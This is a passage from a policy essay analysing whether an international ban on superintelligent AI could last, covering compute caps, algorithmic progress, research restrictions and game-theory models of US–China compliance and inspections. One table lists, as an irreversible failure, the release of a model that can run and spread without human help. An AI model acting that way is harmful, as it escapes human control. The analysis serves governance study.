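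Another problem is that researchers often don't need much compute to discover a method, even if they need a lot to get the most out of it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. MIRI's draft would require a run to be reported only if it were at least 250 times larger.

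Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the total compute behind each discovery, including failed attempts, was higher. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew about 2.5× a year, and Barnett calculates that the typical one could need around 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap might therefore hold back future research more than it would have held back past research. But it would also give researchers a reason to look for methods that work well with little compute, and those methods would do the most damage to a ban.

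DeepSeek is the closest thing to a real test of a compute limit. American export controls limited the company's access to the best chips, but it completed the final training run for V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues from cases like this that models would keep improving even if the world's supply of compute stopped growing. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. DeepSeek also had far more compute than MIRI's draft would allow anyone to use without supervision.

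Two models estimate how much a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so in their model slower growth in compute delays AI both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The calculation is useful, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

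The other is the AI Futures Model, by the AI Futures Project. In the default run using the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, an "automated coder" arrives in 2030. That is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, and superintelligence follows more than five years later, instead of 1.3 years later.

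The result depends heavily on when the freeze happens. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because researchers keep the chips they already have and by 2029 they have many more. The result also depends on the assumption, based partly on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much compute for experiments is worth about 2.5 times as much research effort. The AI Futures Project later moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If it is that close, a freeze in 2027 would probably delay it by much less than nine years.

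### What happens if the limit suddenly goes

Even while a treaty limits training, the amount of training developers could do if the rules changed can keep growing. If chips provide 1.3× as much computing per dollar each year, they will provide 190 times as much after twenty years, and methods that were of little use below the limit could be very useful above it. People call this an overhang, because developers could quickly make much better models if they were allowed to.

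AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to a later jump in AI capabilities only if the cap ends suddenly, because someone repeals or evades it, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. They probably couldn't catch up completely. A company learns from each training run how to do a larger one, and years under a cap would also deprive it of the revenue, staff and research tools that come from better models. If the cap never ends and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter.

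An overhang could make a ban's failure more sudden and more dangerous, though it isn't a reason to expect the ban to fail. A large stock of chips would also give other countries less time to respond to a violation. Matthew Barnett pointed out that an overhang could also make a ban last longer. If everyone expects a jump in capabilities when the ban ends, governments may be afraid to end it, and the jump they fear would grow as they wait.

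Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which is a partial answer to falling training costs. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and shutting down the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but a government that abandoned it would have less to rebuild.

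### Restricting research

A cap on compute probably wouldn't stop algorithmic progress, so MIRI's draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They fear that steady progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone equalled about two years of normal progress. Another such discovery could make the limits ineffective with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might not need many chips.

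The draft would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Such oversight looks more practical if only a few people are critical to the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

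In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. The remaining 0.1% would be five of the companies' technical staff, 70 conference attendees, or thousands of people with basic knowledge. Without the salaries, large experiments and open discussion that researchers have now, they would work much more slowly. But inspectors can't tell what people are thinking about at home, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be enough to develop a different kind of AI.

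Driving research underground would also make the training limits harder to set. The technical body would set them by testing models that developers had trained under supervision, using only approved techniques, so the tests wouldn't reveal a better method that someone had kept secret. Government laboratories would be even harder to check. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett expects that countries that keep inspectors out of their military data centres might also keep them out of classified research programmes, and other countries would worry about secret programmes whether or not they existed.

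Forethought thinks MIRI may need the research ban less than it supposes. If most algorithmic gains depend on large amounts of compute, a firm limit on training would prevent many of them without a ban on research. The same reasoning counts against *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would slow algorithmic research but let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. With that much compute, even a crude version of a good method would produce an improvement that researchers would find hard to miss.

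### When AI can do the research

Interviews with researchers wouldn't help much if AI systems were doing the research. Barnett explains that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If such a model could improve algorithms, a group that never trained a model illegally could still make the limits less effective. Governments would then have to monitor how people used AI models as well as how they trained them, including on clusters that the draft wouldn't cover.

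The draft would let people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that those models could do much to bring about superintelligence. That judgement may be out of date. Sanders and Casar have described today's models as able to automate AI research. If they are right, a treaty that began now would need to supervise the use of those models from the start.

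There is much disagreement about how fast progress would then become. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that algorithms and data would improve by a factor of 100,000 within a year once AI can do the research. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last less than five months. But Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent such rapid progress, because so many past gains seem to have depended on larger training runs. A strict compute limit would make that shortage worse for anyone who obeyed it.

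### Which failures governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* lists the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. The ratings for the technical ones are below. A dangerous model here means one that could cause a catastrophe, help build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

| Area | What goes wrong | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
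| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Hardware | Governments can't track new chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Hardware | Chip owners get around monitoring | Reversible |
| Training limits | Training across many small sites becomes practical | Difficult to reverse |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Training limits | New kinds of AI need less training compute | Almost impossible to reverse |
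| Training limits | Research restrictions fail | Difficult to reverse |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Dangerous models | Somebody releases one | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Dangerous models | Somebody releases one that can run and spread without human help | Almost impossible to reverse |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern makes sense. Governments can seize chips, close factories and replace faulty monitoring equipment, but they can't make people forget a method. A model is also data, and the largest ones with publicly available weights take up only about a terabyte. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. A country that deleted a dangerous model might therefore still be unable to reassure its rivals.

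Barnett doesn't think anyone can identify the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can know before training a model what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, and develop better ways to monitor how chips are used. These steps would not stop AI development, and a government could take all of them before deciding whether it wants a ban.

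## When compliance stops paying in a model of a US–China pause

Nobody could force the United States or China to obey an AI ban, so each would obey only as long as doing so served its interests. Economists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement. Researchers can use game theory to work out when a country would no longer benefit from obeying, and several have applied it to AI since 2024.

### How much a government must care about the future

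Suppose two countries decide each year whether to hold back from building general AI. Each gets a payoff of C if both hold back and R if both race. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > C > R > S. If it is played for only one year, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get R, although both would prefer C.

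Meeting again next year lets them punish each other. Say each country holds back until the other breaks the ban, and then races forever. If a government values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, permanent restraint is worth C/(1 − δ). Breaking the ban is worth T + δR/(1 − δ), which is one good year followed by an endless race. Restraint pays if

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The model by the economist Li Gan, described below, sets C at 2.5 and R at 1. If T, the reward for breaking the ban, is 3.2, a government will keep the ban as long as its δ is at least 0.32, which means caring about next year roughly a third as much as this one. The required δ rises to 0.70 if T is 6, and to 0.83 if T is 10. Two governments could therefore keep a ban easily at first and break it later, without becoming less patient, because the reward for breaking it had grown, for instance because the permitted tools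 had improved.

δ depends on a leader's chance of staying in office as well as on patience. A leader who cares only about what happens while in office, and has a 75% chance of still being there next year, has a δ of at most 0.75. A δ of 0.75 is high enough to sustain compliance when T is 6 but not when T is 10.

### Known and uncertain breaking points

If everyone knew that the temptation to break the ban would become irresistible in 2060, both countries would race that year whatever happened before then. A country would therefore lose nothing by breaking the ban in 2059, so both would race that year too. The same reasoning applies to 2058 and to each earlier year, back to the present. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, gives the standard result that players who know how many rounds there will be defect in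 all of them.

An uncertain breaking point does less damage than a known one, because there is probably always some future cooperation left to lose. If the breaking point has a chance h of arriving before next year, the condition stays the same except that δ(1 − h) replaces δ. A government with a δ of 0.95 that sees a 5% chance each year behaves as if its δ were 0.90, which is high enough for it to keep complying even when T is 10. It would stop complying only if the yearly chance were above 12%. But if everyone expects the chance to pass 12% in 2060 and stay there, then 2060 is a known breaking point.

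This argument requires a lot of foresight, and governments that rarely plan beyond the next election probably wouldn't reason backwards from 2060. An expiry date written into a treaty is a bigger worry, which an indefinite ban at least avoids. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who felt sure nobody would renew a fixed-term agreement could spend its last years preparing to expand.

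### When one violation wins for good

The threat of retaliation deters a violation only if the victim could still retaliate afterwards. If a violation has a chance w of winning for good, after which the violator gets T every year, even a government with unlimited patience will keep the ban only if w is no more than (C − R)/(T − R). This limit is 68% if T is 3.2, 30% if T is 6 and 17% if T is 10. If a violation is certain to win, even a government with unlimited patience will break the ban.

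In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game ends when somebody develops AGI. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one, and AGI may arrive. While AGI seems far off, the returns from ordinary AI matter most. If those returns are better when neither country accelerates, the threat of retaliation can keep both at the slower pace. As AGI gets closer, there is less time for retaliation to do harm, and the decision depends more on how much the winner would gain and how dangerous it would be to hurry. But both countries keep working towards AGI throughout, and one of them is certain to get it. The model therefore describes a slowdown. Its results depend on the game ending with AGI, which a successful ban would prevent.

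### Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause, and how that time would change. Gan models a leader and a follower, partly to test agreements like the five-year pause in Plan A.

The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader (diffusion). If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

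During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so if the follower started a secret programme a year into the pause, its own research would go twice as fast as it would have at the start. Catching up would take 12 months if the programme began at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it began after a year, and 5.74 months if it began after two. By then, the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

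Gan gives each country a payoff of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control, which the two share equally unless one breaks out while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint (C) is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, racing (R) is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1, and an unanswered breakout (T) is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

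Inspectors discover a violation at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If they find it within the response window of w months, the other country restarts and the violator gets only R. The chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and compliance pays if that chance is at least (T − C)/(T − R), or 32%. The same fraction gave the minimum δ in the repeated game. There it measured how much a future punishment had to matter, and here it measures how likely the punishment has to be. Solving for m gives

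m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, that is 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Gan also assigns each country an inspection cost of 27 times m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the most monitoring they will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the inspections needed to deter a violation cost more than a country gains from cooperating.

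| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1, so the pause stops being worthwhile between months 18 and 24. The exact point is month 18.9.

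Gan finds two ways to extend cooperation. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and that limit comes only from the model's end date. The pause is due to end after 36 months, so from month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries can't sustain a pause at all.

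### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs are invented. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control, and the result is very sensitive to them. If T were 3.9 instead of 3.2, with C and R unchanged, the critical window would be about 12 months and the pause would fail almost as soon as it began. If T were 6, the window would be nearly 22 months.

Small delays in restarting matter too. The main example assumes that the leader can restart as soon as inspectors find a violation. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Closer rivals have even less time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is below the critical window on the first day.

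Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position when its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for three years does overtake the leader. But the leader then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If what matters is building that AI first, the follower doesn't succeed by cheating.

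Some of the model's simplifications make a pause look easier than it would be. Monitoring that is barely enough to deter violations would still let 68% of them succeed, which doesn't matter if governments make the same calculation as Gan and never attempt one. Holding the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan also counts only the financial cost of inspections. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) discuss research that attributes the rarity of arms control to the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. They think this danger is manageable for superintelligence as long as it needs huge data centres that look different from most civilian ones.

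However, Gan analyses one decision at one review date. Real governments would meet again and could reward each other for good behaviour, which might make a pause last longer. So 18.9 months isn't a forecast. I'd put more weight on the direction of change, since the response window was shorter by month 24 in every variation Gan tried, except those that started with no window.

### What would stretch months into decades

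The pause has a last date because compute keeps growing. If neither country added any, a secret programme would take as long to catch up in the thirtieth year as in the first, so with everything else fixed, the pause would have no last date. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but it follows from the equations.

Compute wouldn't have to stop growing for cooperation to last. By month 18.9 in the model, each country has about nine times the compute it started with. If ninefold growth took thirty years, at about 7.6% a year, cooperation could last for roughly that long. That limit would be hard to meet because computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year. Countries that only replaced old chips with new ones of the same total value would reach ninefold growth in a little over eight years.

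If better algorithms help a secret programme as much as extra chips would, algorithmic progress of 3× a year is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute after two years. A freeze on hardware alone would then delay Gan's date by only about five months.

Cheaper inspections could make up for some of this. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, while most other ways of checking compliance need years of research. But once the follower can catch up faster than the leader can restart, inspections come too late even if they are free. In Gan's model, the follower reaches that point about five years into the pause if restarting takes a month.

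### Treaties, cartels and shifts in power

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became expensive once enough others had joined. Miotti's plan for an AI coalition with export controls and sanctions relies on the same idea. But losing access to a market is a small penalty compared with what some leaders think superintelligence would bring them. Barrett also showed in a 1994 article that self-enforcing treaties can attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. When it adds a lot, each country gains more by staying out while others comply. An AI ban depends mostly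 on two countries at first, which helps, but it would need more members as training got cheaper.

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner studied cartels whose members are more tempted to cheat at some times than at others. A cartel is hardest to hold together when demand is high, because a company that undercuts the others wins more sales now and is punished later, when demand has probably fallen. The cartel can survive by cutting its price during the boom, which leaves less to gain from cheating. Governments could similarly allow more supervised AI development when the temptation peaked, so that a secret programme would have less of an advantage. With a δ of 0.9 and the earlier values of C and R, restraint holds as long as T is no more than 16. If T jumped to 20 for a year, temporarily relaxing the ban could save the agreement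 by bringing T below about 16. If T kept rising instead of falling back, governments would have to keep relaxing the ban until it forbade very little.

The political scientist Robert Powell studied shifts in power that don't reverse. His *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why countries sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. A country that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and it can't credibly promise now that it won't. Suppose the leader in AI could get 60% of some prize by racing today, after all the costs and risks, but expects to be able to get only 45% in ten years. It will race now unless the follower can make up the difference in advance. The shifts Powell described are often visible, as when one economy outgrows another, but the shift in Gan's model is hidden. The gap in AI capability stays frozen while the capacity to break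 out grows in the data centres.

### If both sides think general AI is lethal

Everything so far assumes that a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. If general AI would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, then T is lower than C, and the game is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so neither needs a threat of punishment to comply. A known end date no longer unravels the agreement, because that preference holds even in the last year.

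An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), works out where the game changes. Count the present situation as 0, winning as W and doom as −D, and let p be the chance that building superintelligence ends in doom. Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative if

p > W/(W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable only when p, the probability of doom, is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because it matters only if a country expects the other to build. One reader objected that W, the value of winning, could be enormous for an individual leader, who might expect superintelligence to cure ageing and would otherwise die. The author replied that this may well influence the heads of AI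 companies but that most people in government aren't thinking about it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty about who would win. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas imply that each will match the other's pause if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A country would pause while the other raced only if it thought catastrophe was nearly nine times as bad. Between those values, both countries pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. A "pause" in this model still ends with somebody building superintelligence safely, so it fits a conditional ban better than a permanent one.

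In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires a lone racer to get 2 and its victim 0, though their table seems to have these two the wrong way round. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect. The figure is so low because they make mutual restraint five times as good as winning alone, which a sceptical government would dispute.

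Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use less dramatic numbers. They assign a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to either losing the race or catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country should cheat only if it thinks moving first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. They also compare agreements that rely on inspectors with agreements that build the rules into the chips. Building the rules into the chips blocks most cheating, but a country that got around them would gain a bigger lead, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

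Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Miotti that no country has an interest in building superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they predict that leaders who understood this would help enforce a treaty out of fear for their own lives. They concede that some leaders may believe AI has a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. By the essay's formula, such a leader would still hold back if they considered everyone's death more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good. Because other leaders might not hold back, Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

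In formal models, danger does not always lead to restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American and Chinese race in stages and finds that repeated play and the option of striking first both make it less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, distinguishes the level of risk from how fast it rises. A firm stops when the next step would add too much danger. If the danger is already severe but no longer rising, the firm has little future left to protect and may as well continue. Governments that had grown used to living with dangerous AI might reason the same way.

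The belief that AI is lethal would also have to last as long as the ban. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. But setting up an institute costs a government very little, and is weak evidence that it would give up a lead. Successful safety research would lower the perceived danger. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and research during a ban cuts the probability of doom from 20% to 5%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

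Fear could weaken retaliation as well. Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks. The AI Futures Project's scenario has much higher ones, with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Under those risks, a leader who discovers that the follower is cheating does better to keep waiting than to join the race. The threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. This is a problem only if one government is more afraid than the other. The more fearful government then has to stop its rival without building the AI it fears, for example through sanctions, sabotage or an attack on the data centres.

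## How permitted AI tools change the gain from breaking a ban

In the game-theory models, a government's reward for breaking a ban is an assumed number. Over several decades the real reward would change, partly because of the AI that the ban leaves legal. Better tools could make general AI easier to build in secret, but they could also give countries less reason to want it.

### What would stay legal

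MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models in use and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and robotics. Scher and colleagues would also let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else its director-general considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. An exempt project could, under supervision, train a model above the 10^24 FLOP limit. After thirty years of such exemptions, the most powerful new models might be medical ones.

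Yudkowsky and Soares expect most people to hardly notice a ban. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they say ChatGPT could stay and people could keep finding new uses for it. They would also allow medical AI that had proper oversight and avoided "dangerous generality". They say society is "mostly not clamoring" for the smarter models a ban would prevent. That may be true of the public, but a ban has to restrain AI companies and armed forces, which may want those models very much.

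The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill lists no exemption for narrow tools. A tool would escape the permanent ban only if it fell outside the definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that somebody could easily modify to match people across a broad range of tasks. If modifying a tool became easier, the unchanged tool could become illegal.

### The expected gain from defection

The gain that a government or company can expect from breaking the ban is roughly

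gain = q(V_general − V_tools) − rL − dS

Here q is the chance that the attempt produces general AI. V_general is what that AI would be worth to the defector, and V_tools is what the defector could get from legal tools. r is the defector's estimate of the chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe, and L is the loss if it does. d is the chance that others detect and punish the violation, and S is the loss from that punishment. The defector is better off breaking the ban if the gain is above zero.

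Suppose that when a ban begins, a defector has a 5% chance of success and general AI would be worth 100 more than the legal tools. The first term is then 5. Thirty years later, better tools have cut the extra value to 60 but raised the chance of success to 50%, so the first term is 30. If the other two terms together subtract 20 throughout, the expected gain rises from −15 to +10. The first term would have stayed at 5 only if the tools had cut the extra value to 10.

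But q can't rise above 100%, while the extra value can keep falling. Here is the same made-up case over a longer period.

| Years into the ban | Chance of success | Extra value of general AI | First term | Gain if the other terms cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 5 | −15 |
| 15 | 20% | 85 | 17 | −3 |
| 30 | 50% | 60 | 30 | +10 |
| 45 | 80% | 35 | 28 | +8 |
| 60 | 95% | 15 | 14 | −6 |

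The temptation to break the ban is greatest in the middle decades, when the permitted tools can help someone build general AI but don't yet provide enough of what they want from it. If the ban lasted through those decades, it might become easier to keep.

The table simplifies by holding the fear of catastrophe constant. An attempt that fails to produce general AI probably can't cause the feared catastrophe, so r should rise with q. If general AI, once built, has a chance c of causing a catastrophe, the gain becomes q(V_general − V_tools − cL) − dS. If a leader puts c at 20% and L at 400, cL is 80. This leader would want general AI if it were worth 100 more than the tools, but not if it were worth only 60 more, even if success were certain and nobody would ever find out. Good tools could therefore remove the temptation for leaders who are this worried.

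### How tools would help a defector

A secret project is less likely to succeed the longer it takes, because inspectors have more time to find it. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, a project that needs ten years has a 35% chance of finishing undetected. If permitted AI tools let its researchers work twice as fast, the project needs five years and its chance rises to 59%.

Permitted AI tools could also help a country that broke the ban get hardware. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the design of better AI chips but not of better phone chips, and engineers could use much the same design software for both. A government that left the treaty could start work on general AI in the data centres that had run the tools.

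Permitting AI tools has a more mixed effect on the supply of skilled staff. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. An industry making legal AI tools could do the same for researchers whose work the ban had ended, leaving fewer of them for a secret project to recruit. But it would also keep their skills up to date and train their successors. Without such an industry, much of that expertise might disappear within a generation.

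The model a defector most wanted might not look very dangerous. Peter Barnett expects strong incentives to build models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of a system that could do harm directly. In the formula, r would look small to the defector even if the real risk were high.

### What general AI would add to growth

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI companies are racing to replace human labour and capture a significant share of the world's economic output, which is about $100 trillion a year. Even 1% of that would be $1 trillion a year, far more than most fines or trade sanctions would cost. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty" as well as fines.

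General AI's effect on growth could matter more than the initial gain. If an economy would grow by 3% a year with legal tools and 4% with general AI, general AI would make it about a third larger after thirty years. Economists disagree about whether the difference would come close to one percentage point, and it could be much larger. Every permitted tool that raised productivity would also lead people to imagine what a more general one could do and raise their estimate of V_general.

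However, existing models may still be able to add a lot to the economy. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation were enough for "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth", even if nobody trained a larger one. Today's models are much more capable. If Webb is right, V_tools would keep rising for the first generation of a ban, and voters might not feel they were missing much. Pressure to break the ban could build once that growth ran out, and by then most of the politicians who passed it would have retired.

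### Aguirre's and Drexler's cases for tools

Aguirre would stop AI development before any system combined high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these could be legal, though those with two would need careful management. Aguirre claims that these legal systems could provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. No model had used more than 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote, so AlphaFold must have used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would start to require permission.

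Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without general AI, and calls this "a real cost". The argument for waiting is that humanity can still enjoy most of the benefits once it knows how to build general AI safely, but can't undo a catastrophe. This argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for a 75-year-old president, who won't live to see those benefits.

Aguirre's tools would also be more powerful than MIRI's. Aguirre proposes an initial compute cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and suggests that developers might spend half their budget on general training and half on a specialty. Such a tool would be superhuman in its specialty and have "near-human general intelligence". It would satisfy more of the demand for general AI, but a defector who started with it would also need much less work to build general AI.

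In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a large collection of specialised AI services could do everything people would want from a general AI agent. One service might translate, another design bridges and another coordinate the rest. If the collection is comprehensive, a single autonomous system that does all these things adds little value. Advanced services could also help detect people trying to build dangerous systems.

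In Drexler's world, the extra value in the formula is close to zero, and q is close to 100% because the services would include AI research, which could help someone build a general agent. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks somebody will probably build general AI unless others actively prevent it. An indefinite ban couldn't allow all of these services, since it would have to forbid automated AI research. It might therefore leave the world in the middle rows of the table, where tools help a defector but don't make general AI redundant.

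### Whether tools would stay tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, doubts that people would be content with tools that only give advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents, which act on their own, would be more useful and more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest step limits how much you can gain by speeding up the others. Suppose a machine spends 50 hours on a task and a person then spends 50 hours checking its work. Removing the person makes the task twice as fast. If a better machine does its part in 5 hours, the whole task takes 55, and removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. So the temptation to remove human oversight grows as the tool improves. People may also become worse at checking. Branwen writes that by around 2007, victories in chess between teams of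 humans and computers increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other half is that an AI can learn more from the same resources if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when not to act.

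*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering a tool that only makes plans. If its owner asks how best to use the available resources, which include the AI itself, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies already build agents because their customers want them.

These arguments are convincing about autonomy, but a ban on general AI doesn't have to forbid autonomy. A self-driving car can operate without a human even though it can't do unrelated work such as accounting. The bigger problem for a ban is that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, as Aguirre concedes in a footnote. Self-driving has been difficult partly because a car needs a lot of general knowledge about the world to deal with unusual situations. Decades of work on permitted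 agents, each meant for one job, could produce systems that are fairly easy to turn into general ones.

### How wide the gap is in late 2026

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers were easy to check.

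AI models do less well when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Newsroom America also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A defector would therefore still need able researchers to decide what was worth trying, and inspectors could watch for such researchers.

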